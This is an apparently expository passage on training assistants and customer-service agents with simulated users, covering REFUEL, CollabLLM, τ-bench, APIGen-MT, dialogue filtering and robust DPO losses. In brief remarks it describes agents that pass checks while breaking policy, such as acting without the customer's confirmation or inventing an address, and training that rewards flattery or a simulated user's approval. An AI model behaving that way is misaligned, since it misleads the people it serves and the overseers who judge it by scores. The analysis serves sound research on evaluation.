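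Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, had already found a way to use simulated futures without throwing away the size of the gap. Their method, REFUEL, simulates a conversation with the current model, picks one turn at random, goes back to it and samples a second reply. Both versions then run to the end, at most five turns in all, and a reward model scores each complete conversation. Because the two versions share everything before the chosen turn, the difference in their final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in long-run value between the two replies. REFUEL trains the model to match that difference by minimising

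$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[r(s_{\text{end}}) - r(s'_{\text{end}})\big]\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the shared conversation, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $\pi_t$ is the current model, $\pi$ is the updated one, $r$ is the final score, and $\eta$ sets how far one update can move the model. Squared error is smallest at the average, so if one pair of futures puts B ahead by 0.3 and a similar pair puts A ahead by 0.1, the best fit is a lead of 0.1 for B. The noise averages out over many examples, so one future per reply is enough.

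Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the model's replies with those of the original model in 500 conversations. After one iteration, REFUEL won 54.6% of comparisons at the first turn and 59.4% at the fifth. A DPO version that also simulated the rest of each conversation, but started from recorded ones, fell from 57.4% to 49.2% over the same turns. The researchers attribute this drop to covariate shift, a mismatch between training and use. A model trained only on other models' conversations has had no practice continuing from its own earlier replies, which it must do by turn five. CollabLLM's online stage addresses the same problem.

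*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead uses a separate learned reward for each turn. In a maths tutoring conversation, the reply that cleared up an ambiguity at the start consistently received the highest reward from training step 20 onwards.

### A user who always answers

All of these calculations assume that the simulated user behaves as real users do. An "unbiased" estimate is unbiased only for conversations with that simulator, and sampling more continuations does not remove systematic errors in the simulator's behavior.

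To continue the invented example, suppose that B's conversation scores 0.7 when the user answers its question and 0.1 when the user ignores it. If a share $q$ of people answer, B scores $0.1 + 0.6q$ on average, which beats A's 0.3 only if more than a third of people answer. If the simulated user always answers, B's estimated score is 0.7 whatever $q$ is. If only a quarter of real people would answer, B's true average is 0.25 and A is the better reply, but the simulation puts B ahead by 0.4. Simulating more futures doesn't correct this error, because the simulated user answers in all of them.

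Pranav M R and colleagues write the value of a question $a$, given the conversation $h$ so far, in a form that shows where the simulator comes in:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

$U(y)$ is how useful outcome $y$ is to the user, and $o$ is the user's response to the assistant's question. The value of asking is the highest expected usefulness once the response is known, minus the highest expected usefulness without asking. Only the first term depends on $o$, so a simulator that gives unrealistically helpful responses raises the estimated value of asking questions but doesn't change the estimated value of answering directly.

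The instructions for CollabLLM's simulated user favor an assistant that asks questions. GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user, must be vague in its early messages, make occasional spelling mistakes and avoid being too detailed. It can also see the finished goal document, and if the assistant asks for details, it must "provide the necessary information". The simulated user therefore starts by withholding what the assistant needs, then supplies it on request. No instruction makes it ignore questions or tire of answering them.

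A cooperative simulator can also hide obvious mistakes. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes an assistant trained with reinforcement learning to find out people's preferences. In one conversation, it began every question with "You mentioned" or a close variant, followed by a preference the user had never expressed. The simulated user accepted these claims, so the fault went unnoticed during training. Four of the five questions produced no useful information.

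A weak simulator can introduce the opposite bias, because its wrong replies make good questions look useless. Li and colleagues checked replies to eight ambiguous requests by hand and found that a simulator with 3 billion parameters stayed consistent with its hidden intent in one case, while one with 7 billion did so in all eight. With the smaller simulator, the assistant asked about fewer ambiguous requests and gave worse answers after asking.

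Zhang and colleagues' labels offer some protection against needless questions. For a request with several known meanings, they simulate one user for each meaning and score a reply by the share of users who end up with the right answer for their meaning. If a question satisfies two of three users and a direct answer satisfies one, the question is preferred. Ties go to the direct answer, which slightly discourages asking. In their tests, GPT-4 played the simulated user and could also decline to answer a question that didn't bear on the ambiguity, which counted as a failure.

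Models that learned from these labels gave better answers than models that learned from a standard reward model, which looked only at the question. For Llama 2, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 32.8 against 28.3. The gains were 5.6 points for Llama 3 and 4.4 for Gemma. These models always asked a question first, and learning when to ask was harder. A Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, barely more than the 52.1% from random choices at the same rate. It did better on a more practical measure, deciding to answer directly when the request was clear and its answer was right, where it scored 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices.

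### Documents, code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on three tasks, in which the simulated user wanted a document resembling a published article, a working program, or the solution to a hard competition problem. They compared it with the untrained Llama model, both with and without instructions to ask questions and make suggestions.

| Model | Documents: overlap with the article | Code: pass rate (%) | Mathematics: problems solved (%) | Interactivity (documents / code / mathematics) |
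|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Untrained, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the model with instructions. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The 4-point gain is in mathematics and amounts to eight more problems out of 200. Chance could explain it, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. All three tasks improved, though, and conversations became about 13% shorter. PPO did better still on documents (38.5) and code (14.0).

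The interactivity ratings rose much more, by 46.3% on average, but they are weaker evidence because the training reward included an interactivity rating. When training on documents moved from offline to online, interactivity rose by ten points and overlap with the article by only 0.4. GPT-4o-mini also played the user in both training and testing, so these results can't show whether the assistant had learned habits that suit that particular simulator.

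For document writing, Wu and colleagues compared rewards using windows of one, two and three turns with rewards for the immediate reply alone, including one with the same task, token and judge scores but no simulated future. Wider windows tended to give better documents and more efficient conversations, and the researchers chose two turns as a compromise between performance and cost. A short window gives no credit for a question whose benefit appears only after four turns. Backgammon programs that cut simulated games short faced the same problem. The program in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* plays a few moves ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting position. CollabLLM has no such estimate and scores the conversation as it stands at the end of the window.

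Simulating more turns gives the simulation more chances to drift from what a person would do. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), on evaluating how engaging a chatbot is, found that averaging scores over three or four simulated turns is a good default. When it scored only the last turn, F1, a measure of correct classification, fell from 83.5% after three turns to 57.5% after eight.

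### The cost of asking more

To see whether the behaviour carried over to other tasks, Wu and colleagues tested the model trained on coding with Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, some of which are ambiguous. For example, in a story about a trip to the zoo with grandparents, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. The trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But it also asked for clarification on 27.7% of the unambiguous questions, up from 9.6%.

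Wu and colleagues present this as successful generalisation, because the average of the two accuracies rose from 53.3% to 62.6%. That average weights both kinds of question equally. With these figures, the trained model chooses the right action more often overall only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. The training would have lowered the overall accuracy of an assistant that mostly gets clear requests.

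*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on an 8-billion-parameter model, found that encouraging more clarifying questions lowered task scores in mathematics, coding and writing. Its method has the assistant draft a reply, predict the user's reaction and revise the draft before showing it. This raised accuracy in mathematics from 74.1% with plain GRPO to 79.6%. Adding training on these predictions also cut the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Unlike STaR-GATE, which masked out the simulated user's words, this method trains the assistant to predict them. The risk is that the assistant also learns to expect things the simulator does that people don't.

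### What 201 people thought of it

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant worked with the untrained model, the model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM, without knowing which. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised participants' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the model told to ask questions.

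The satisfaction figure matches the percentage-point gap between the shares of people who rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10. Those shares were 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the untrained model. Most people in both groups rated their document at least good (91.4% with CollabLLM and 88.5% with the untrained model). Ratings of the untrained model fell as the conversation went on, while those of CollabLLM rose. One participant liked that CollabLLM made you "think of things you never thought of", and another complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

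This is evidence that training with a simulated user can help people, but the study made its participants unusually similar to the simulator. Before the conversation, they had to write answers to at least six questions about their topic. The instructions then asked them not to paste in all their notes at once and to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges. An assistant that asks questions suits people who have answers ready and have been told to reveal them gradually. Suh and colleagues later used a similar roleplayer with different tasks and training, and found almost no benefit. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one in only 50.6% of comparisons.

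Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given. The training reward does little to discourage this. The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, will supply the same detail twice without complaining, and at the penalty rate for documents, a repeated question and answer of 60 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.006 points.

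## Filtering simulated dialogues before training

It is hard to be sure whether a simulated conversation about a blog post went well. Customer service is easier to check, because the company's records show whether a refund was made. Developers of customer-service agents (assistants that can use tools, such as a function that cancels an order) can therefore generate many simulated dialogues and train only on those that ended successfully. This removes many of the agent's mistakes, but it removes the simulated customer's mistakes only if they change the outcome.

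### One correct ending

Much of this work builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the company Sierra. It simulates an online shop and an airline, each with a database, tools and a written policy for the agent to follow. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

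The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so she can't have both. Returning the bottle saves 54.04 and the exchange saves 41.64. The score for the dialogue is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, in which Mei has returned the bottle and nothing else has changed. $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts. If either is 0, the score is 0. The agent can look up any number of records along the way, and the conversation can take any course.

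This works only if each task has a single correct ending. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones with low success rates for ambiguous instructions. Even so, they traced four of the 40 failed dialogues they examined to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. They also warn that a full score doesn't prove that the agent behaved properly. The agent might have returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database the same.

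### When the customer gets it wrong

A simulated customer's mistake can fail an agent that did nothing wrong. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an extension of the original benchmark, gives an example from the shop. The agent asks the customer to confirm a change to an order, because it can make such a change only once. The customer agrees, but includes the marker that ends the conversation in the same message. The agent never makes the change, so the database is wrong and the score is zero.

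A simulated customer's mistake can also let an agent pass when it should have failed. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a phone-support customer who opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his number before the agent had asked for either. An agent that would have forgotten to ask who was calling can still succeed with this customer. *τ²-Bench*'s current error labels cover both customer errors that hinder the agent and those that help it succeed inappropriately. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, uses these labels.

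To measure how common such errors are, Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both sides. The simulated customer made a mistake in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop ones. The mistake was critical, making the task impossible, in 13% of airline and 12% of shop conversations. This definition excludes mistakes that let an agent pass when it should have failed, so the share of wrong scores could be higher. In most of the critical airline errors, the customer forgot a constraint. One customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but told the agent to find other flights.

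Errors were rarer in a new phone-support setting where the simulated customer also has tools, at 16%, with 6% critical. If the agent asks about airplane mode, the simulator can call a function that reads the status of a mock phone, so it has less to make up. But the simulator doesn't always use its tools. In one of Jain and Sandhu's dialogues, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but called no function, and the agent got full marks even though the phone stayed in airplane mode.

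Later audits report very different error rates. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found critical errors by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 conversations (2%). *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) found them in 244 of 872 conversations (28%) from a version of the benchmark whose customers have difficult traits. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, an LLM judge found critical errors in 24% of conversations with one model as the customer and 50% with another. The audits used different models, tasks and reviewers, so they don't establish a single rate. Newer models clearly still make these errors, and developers have to measure the error rate of the particular simulator they use.

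### Drafting the task before the conversation

Salesforce's *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of benchmark to generate training data. Its main idea is to decide the correct outcome before the conversation starts. It begins with a map of the shop's and airline's tools, in which two tools are linked if one can use the other's output and the policy allows them together. A program takes a random walk through this map to get a plausible sequence of actions, then adds policy rules, customer records and a persona. From this material, a language model writes the customer's instruction, the actions that would fulfil it and the information the agent should give.

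A program then runs the draft's actions in a copy of the environment to check that they work, tests them against policy rules written as code, and records what changed in the database. A committee of LLM judges compares that change with the instruction and votes on whether it does what the customer wanted. If a draft fails, the model that wrote it gets a summary of the faults and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of the tasks passed, compared with 28% without it.

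Long tasks are hard to draft all at once, so Prabhakar and colleagues also build them by joining shorter tasks that have already passed the checks. They repeat the policy check on the combined task, since two tasks that pass separately can conflict when joined. For example, a customer can't both return and cancel the same order.

The conversation takes place only after this, with GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated customer receives the instruction and the persona but no information about the tools. Over a long conversation, it tends to drift from its instruction or go along with something else the agent suggests. To prevent this, it writes four versions of each message, criticises them and sends the one that fits the instruction best.

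Prabhakar and colleagues tested this steadier simulated customer in five runs of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o's average success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, and the variance between runs fell from 11.1 to 2.6. With their own trained agent, the average rose from 67.1% to 68.8%, a gain no larger than its standard error. The lower variance is useful, but the success rate may have risen either because the customer's mistakes no longer made good agents fail or because the customer became easier to serve.

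The last filter discards every conversation in which the final database or the agent's answers differ from those fixed in advance. The program tries each task up to three times and keeps every distinct successful conversation. The success rate at this stage was 67%. A typical conversation had six customer turns and seven tool calls. The agent in training then learns to imitate the GPT-4o agent's messages, with the customer's words masked out of the loss, as in STaR-GATE.

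On τ-bench, the largest trained model, with 70 billion parameters, completed 56.2% of tasks, averaged over the shop and the airline, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. It also beat GPT-4o, which had generated the agent's side of the training data and scored 52.9%. A model can outperform the one that generated its training data in this way because the filter keeps only the successful dialogues. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 54.6%, against 24.7% for a Qwen model of the same size without this training. These results are from early 2025. In Jain and Sandhu's tests with the later version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed up to 89% of the shop tasks and 92% of the airline tasks, depending on which model played the customer.

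The 18-point gain over Llama doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the main experiments include no model trained on the unfiltered conversations and the training mix also included other tool-use data. The training tasks also used the same tools and policies as the test, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the test's shop and airline. However, the 70-billion-parameter model also ranked first on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate test of tool use, with 78.2%. No people talked to the agents in either test.

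### Checking the customer during the conversation

A filter applied after the conversation ends discards the good messages along with the bad one. The alternative is to catch the bad message before the agent sees it. *DuetSim* (2024) simulates the user with two language models. One drafts the reply, and the other checks it against the goal and the conversation so far, then sends feedback if something is wrong. APIGen-MT's self-critique has a similar purpose, but the model judges its own drafts, so it is more likely to miss their errors.

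Small improvements per message matter because errors accumulate over a conversation. Suppose each of a customer's six messages independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. Then $1 - 0.98^6$, or 11%, of conversations contain at least one wrong message. If a checker catches half of the errors, the share falls to 6%.

A checker that looks at one message at a time can miss what the customer never says. Each of Mei Davis's messages might be fine on its own, but she might end the conversation without mentioning that she wants whichever option saves more. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) addresses this by using a language model to split the customer's goal into parts and update the status of each part after every turn. A preference starts as misaligned and becomes aligned when the customer expresses it. A task starts as incomplete and moves to attempted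 and then complete. The customer's profile starts as aligned and switches permanently to misaligned if the customer ever acts out of character. If Mei tried to hang up with her preference still marked as misaligned, a developer could make the simulator continue or discard the dialogue.

Simple rules can catch some faults. For example, a chat model playing the user sometimes leaves that role and starts doing the task itself. To detect this, *PersonaForge* (2026) flags any user message longer than 1,500 characters, since 99.2% of follow-up messages from real users are shorter. It checks flagged messages for pasted code, which is a legitimate reason for a long message, and cuts off conversations where the roles have switched.

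### Filters in the laboratories' reports

Large laboratories apply the same approach to more tools than anyone could write policies for. Moonshot AI's 2025 introduction to its open model Kimi K2 describes hundreds of domains and thousands of tools, some real and some synthetic. Agents with different sets of tools talk to simulated users, and every task has a rubric that lists what counts as success. An LLM judge compares the results with the rubric and keeps the good ones for training.

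A rubric can cover things that a database doesn't record, such as whether the agent asked before it cancelled an order. Unlike a database comparison, though, a judge can make mistakes. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), which trained agents in simulated software environments, people agreed with a judge of this kind on 95% of the trajectories they checked. Of the ten disagreements, eight were over trajectories that the judge had accepted. Those numbers imply about 200 trajectories in total, so if the judge accepted half of them, about 8% of the accepted ones were faulty. Kimi's page gives no such figure. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) criticizes the reports on Kimi K2 and several other leading models for neither releasing the synthetic data nor explaining in detail how it was made. Filtering by a judge can also backfire when training rewards the assistant for a simulated user's approval.

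More recent reports add checks on how the agent reached its result. *Fara-1.5* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, uses three filters. One checks that the result is correct, another that the agent didn't waste steps, and the third that it consulted the user where it should have. The third is needed because an agent that invented a customer's address instead of asking for it could pass the other two. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compares both the final state and the agent's actions with a reference, and kept 6,718 of 12,490 simulated dialogues. More dialogues failed on the actions (4,627) than on the final state (2,282), often because the agent had called a tool before it had the information it needed.

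Other developers try to prevent faults at the drafting stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a different family of models despite its name, samples tasks as paths through a map of tools, so that a task can't require a tool that doesn't exist. APIGen-MT also samples tasks this way.

### What a filter leaves behind

Take 1,000 simulated dialogues, of which 100 are faulty. A filter removes 80% of the faulty ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. That leaves 20 faulty dialogues and 855 sound ones, so 2.3% of the remaining data is faulty. In general, if $f$ is the share of faulty dialogues, $d$ the share of these that the filter removes, and $c$ the share of sound dialogues that it removes, the faulty share afterwards is

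$$f' = \frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)(1-c)}$$

Filtering cuts the faulty share from 10% to 2.3% and loses only 45 good dialogues. However, the 20 faulty dialogues that remain are the ones the filter can't detect, rather than a random fifth of the original 100. They may well all have the same fault, so filtering can leave fewer but more systematic errors.

Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that filtering dialogues by outcome leaves in many where the simulated user made errors. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent, had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks, and used an LLM judge to check whether each customer had followed its instructions. Of the dialogues in which the agent succeeded, 24.4% contained at least one violation. Customers who abandoned or changed their goal lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 percentage points on average, so an outcome filter would catch many of them. The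 most common violation, giving information before the agent asked for it, lowered the success rate by only 4 points, so an outcome filter would let nearly all of these dialogues through.

Those dialogues still differ from the ones the developer wanted. When customers volunteered too much, successful agents made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. An agent trained to imitate them gets less practice at finding out what it needs to know, and might struggle with a person who just says the phone doesn't work. Jain and Sandhu didn't train an agent, so this is a prediction. Some developers instead train agents with incomplete replies. A check of the customers' actual tool calls also found 54 phone-support dialogues in which the customer had skipped a required action. Jain and Sandhu's judge had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

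The 45 sound dialogues that the filter removed also matter. Suppose that 90 of the original 900 sound dialogues were with difficult customers, who ramble, change their minds or misunderstand the question. These dialogues are messy and look faulty, so suppose they make up 40 of the 45 removed. That leaves 50 dialogues with difficult customers, and their share of the sound dialogues falls from 10% to 5.8%. The data is cleaner by the developer's measure, but the agent gets about half as much practice with the people who most need patience.

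Even a perfect outcome filter skews the training data towards easy customers if agents fail more often with difficult ones. Barres and colleagues found that agents tended to do better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of conversations with easy customers and 30% with difficult ones, and tries each task three times, as in APIGen-MT. Each easy task then contributes an average of 2.7 dialogues and each difficult one 0.9, so a dataset built from equal numbers of easy and difficult tasks ends up with three times as many dialogues with easy customers. The developer can restore the balance by making more attempts with the difficult personas, but only for the kinds of difficulty that the personas include.

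Some of the mistakes that filters remove are ones that real people also make, such as forgetting constraints or hanging up too early. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that when people played the customer in *τ²-Bench*, agents succeeded in 61% of conversations, or 75% excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment. A developer has good reason to discard a conversation that penalizes the agent for the customer's mistake, but an agent that never meets such a customer in training won't learn to ask, "Is there anything else I should know before I book this?"

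### When there is no outcome to check

A conversation about a cover letter or a quarrel with a friend leaves no database to check. The developer may have only preference pairs, an unknown number of which are labelled the wrong way round. The developer can change the loss to allow for wrong labels instead of trying to find them. The two usual methods modify DPO and assume that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed.

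Label smoothing treats every label as partly wrong. With $S$ as before for how far training has moved the assistant towards the winning reply, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(S) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-S)$$

a form that *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) also gives. For a single pair, this is smallest when $\sigma(S) = 1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, training stops at 80% confidence in the label, where ordinary DPO would keep pushing towards certainty.

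Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the reversed label instead of adding it, then rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(S) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-S)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, this is ordinary DPO when $\varepsilon$ is 0. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the denominator is zero and the loss is undefined, because the labels contain no information.

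The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduced the share favouring the honest reply from 70% to 62%. The robust loss gives the honest reply a total weight of (0.62 × 0.8 − 0.38 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.70, which matches the original share. Label smoothing gives it 0.57, which is further from 0.70 than the raw labels' 0.62. Smoothing limits the influence of any single wrong label, but it doesn't restore the original share. In the experiments of *Provably Robust DPO*, the robust loss did significantly better than both ordinary DPO and label smoothing.

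The developer has to know $\varepsilon$, though. With a guess of 0.3 in this example, the robust loss would put the honest share at 80%. A more serious problem is that simulated users often don't make random errors. Here are the same losses, all with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, applied to the random flips and to the earlier simulator with a 40% bias to flattery:

| Loss | Fitted score gap, 20% random flips | Fitted score gap, 40% bias to flattery |
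|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | +0.49 | −0.32 |
| Label smoothing | +0.29 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | +0.85 | −0.55 |

People's true preferences correspond to a gap of +0.85. Robust DPO recovers this gap from the data with random flips. With the biased simulator, all three losses favour flattery, robust DPO most strongly. Robust DPO assumes that random noise has hidden part of a real preference, so it strengthens the majority preference in the data. No value of $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 would change the sign of the gap.

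A developer who knew that the simulator leans towards flattery, and how often, could correct for the bias. Here, dividing the observed 42% by 0.6, the share of cases without the bias, gives the true 70%. But the developer would need labels from people to detect the bias and measure how often it occurs.

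## How role-playing models differ from human users

Several research groups have collected the human data needed to detect a simulator's bias. Some gave people and language models the same tasks, and others compared simulated messages with recorded messages from people. They found large differences, but most didn't test whether these differences do any harm when an assistant is trained on simulated conversations.

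### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

Assistant training rewards complete, well-organised and unambiguous text. People asking for help seldom write like that, partly because typing takes effort. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chat model instructed to act as a person keeps many of its assistant habits. Working at Microsoft, the team built UserLM, a simulator fine-tuned on the user's side of real conversations.

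The simulator's training data came from WildChat, with near-duplicates removed because a single template accounted for 81,196 conversations. GPT-4o then summarised each remaining conversation as a general goal. The goals are general because the simulator just repeats a complete one, but without any goal it can't be directed to a task. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one in which the correct output is a marker that ends the conversation. The final training set came from 343,951 conversations.

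Naous and colleagues first measured how well each model predicts what people wrote, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the $N$ tokens in the users' messages. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between seven equally likely ones. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM scored 7.4, while an assistant model of the same size scored 36.3. Training on users' messages lowers perplexity almost by definition, so the lower score mainly shows that the training carried over to new people.

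A comparison of starting points is better evidence that assistant training makes a model worse at imitating users. One version of UserLM started from a base model, which had only learned to continue ordinary text, and another started from the assistant version of that model. Both then trained on the same messages. A detector of AI-written text rated the first version's messages 80% likely to be human-written and the second's 57%. The second version also copied more words from the goal it was given, though it was slightly better at staying in role.

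### Six tests of acting like a user

Naous and colleagues also compared UserLM with GPT-4o on six behaviours. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a user, spread its request over several messages and make occasional typing errors.

| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages (%) | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the goal (%) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
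| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1, %) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's estimate that a person wrote the message (%) | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original goal (%) | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

In the role test, GPT-4o plays a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. In 61% of cases, GPT-4o left the user's role and tried to answer. In the goal test, the assistant can't answer the question and suggests something else. For example, when the user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", the assistant suggests exploring unusual instruments. GPT-4o failed to stick to its question in 29% of these cases.

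Nobody ran these two tests on people, some of whom would surely have accepted the suggestion. A score near 100% could therefore mean that the simulator accepts such suggestions less often than people would.

The results only partly support the paper's claim that better assistants make worse user simulators. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at ending conversations, staying in role and keeping to its goal, but better on the other three tests.

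### A 17-point drop in the assistant's score

Naous and colleagues tested how much the simulated user affects an assistant's score, using GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 programming and mathematics tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did.

One task asks for a function that sorts the numbers from 1 to 9 in a list, reverses them and replaces each with its English name. When GPT-4o played the user, it described the steps in similar words each time. UserLM might ask the assistant to "ignore" numbers outside the range, or to "translate" each digit. It also repeated required information much more often, and its conversations varied more in length. An assistant trained only with GPT-4o as the user could learn to rely on tidy, step-by-step requests, although this experiment did not involve training an assistant.

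Unrealistic difficulty may account for some of the drop. UserLM often added demands, such as naming the function "rabbit", and an answer that follows such a demand may no longer fit the original task. Naous and colleagues also found UserLM's unfiltered messages too poor for the experiment. They discarded any message over 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem, and they stopped UserLM from ending the conversation. The word limit forces the user to spread the request over several turns, which adds to the difficulty. No people attempted the same tasks, so the experiment can't show whether 57% or 75% is closer to the result with human users.

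### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, compares simulated users with human ones. Three people played the customer in each of 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and 31 simulators then played the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the simulators that were general chat models, and succeeded in 77.8% of conversations with the easiest one.

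The agent scored lower with UserLM than with people, but that doesn't mean UserLM is more realistic than simulators that raise the score. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its messages contained almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers as people's messages did. Zhou and colleagues attribute UserLM's results to difficulty following complex instructions. It was trained on short, general goals, so it may still simulate ordinary chat well.

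The chat models were too polite and too thorough. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the return in three turns, while the person took eight.

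The simulated customers also seldom pushed back. In an airline task, the agent looked up a reservation for a different trip. The human user refused to go ahead and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. An agent trained with customers like this could learn not to check reservations, because acting on the wrong one may draw no objection during the conversation. In τ-bench the database comparison would still catch the error, but training based on the user's approval would not.

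Zhou and colleagues compared success rates separately from behaviour. They sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

where $S_b$ is the set of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. GPT-4o's error was 0.096, meaning that the success rates differed by about 10 points on average. That is close to the 0.081 between one group of people and another, so a simulator can predict how often an agent will succeed without talking much like a customer.

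On an index combining behaviour, success rates and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so another prompt might still work.

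The human customers were paid participants in the United States who were also playing a role. The researchers kept only conversations in which an LLM judge rated the participant as following the instructions well, so the real gap could be larger. A customer whose parcel was really missing might be considerably less cooperative.

### Shoppers who stay patient

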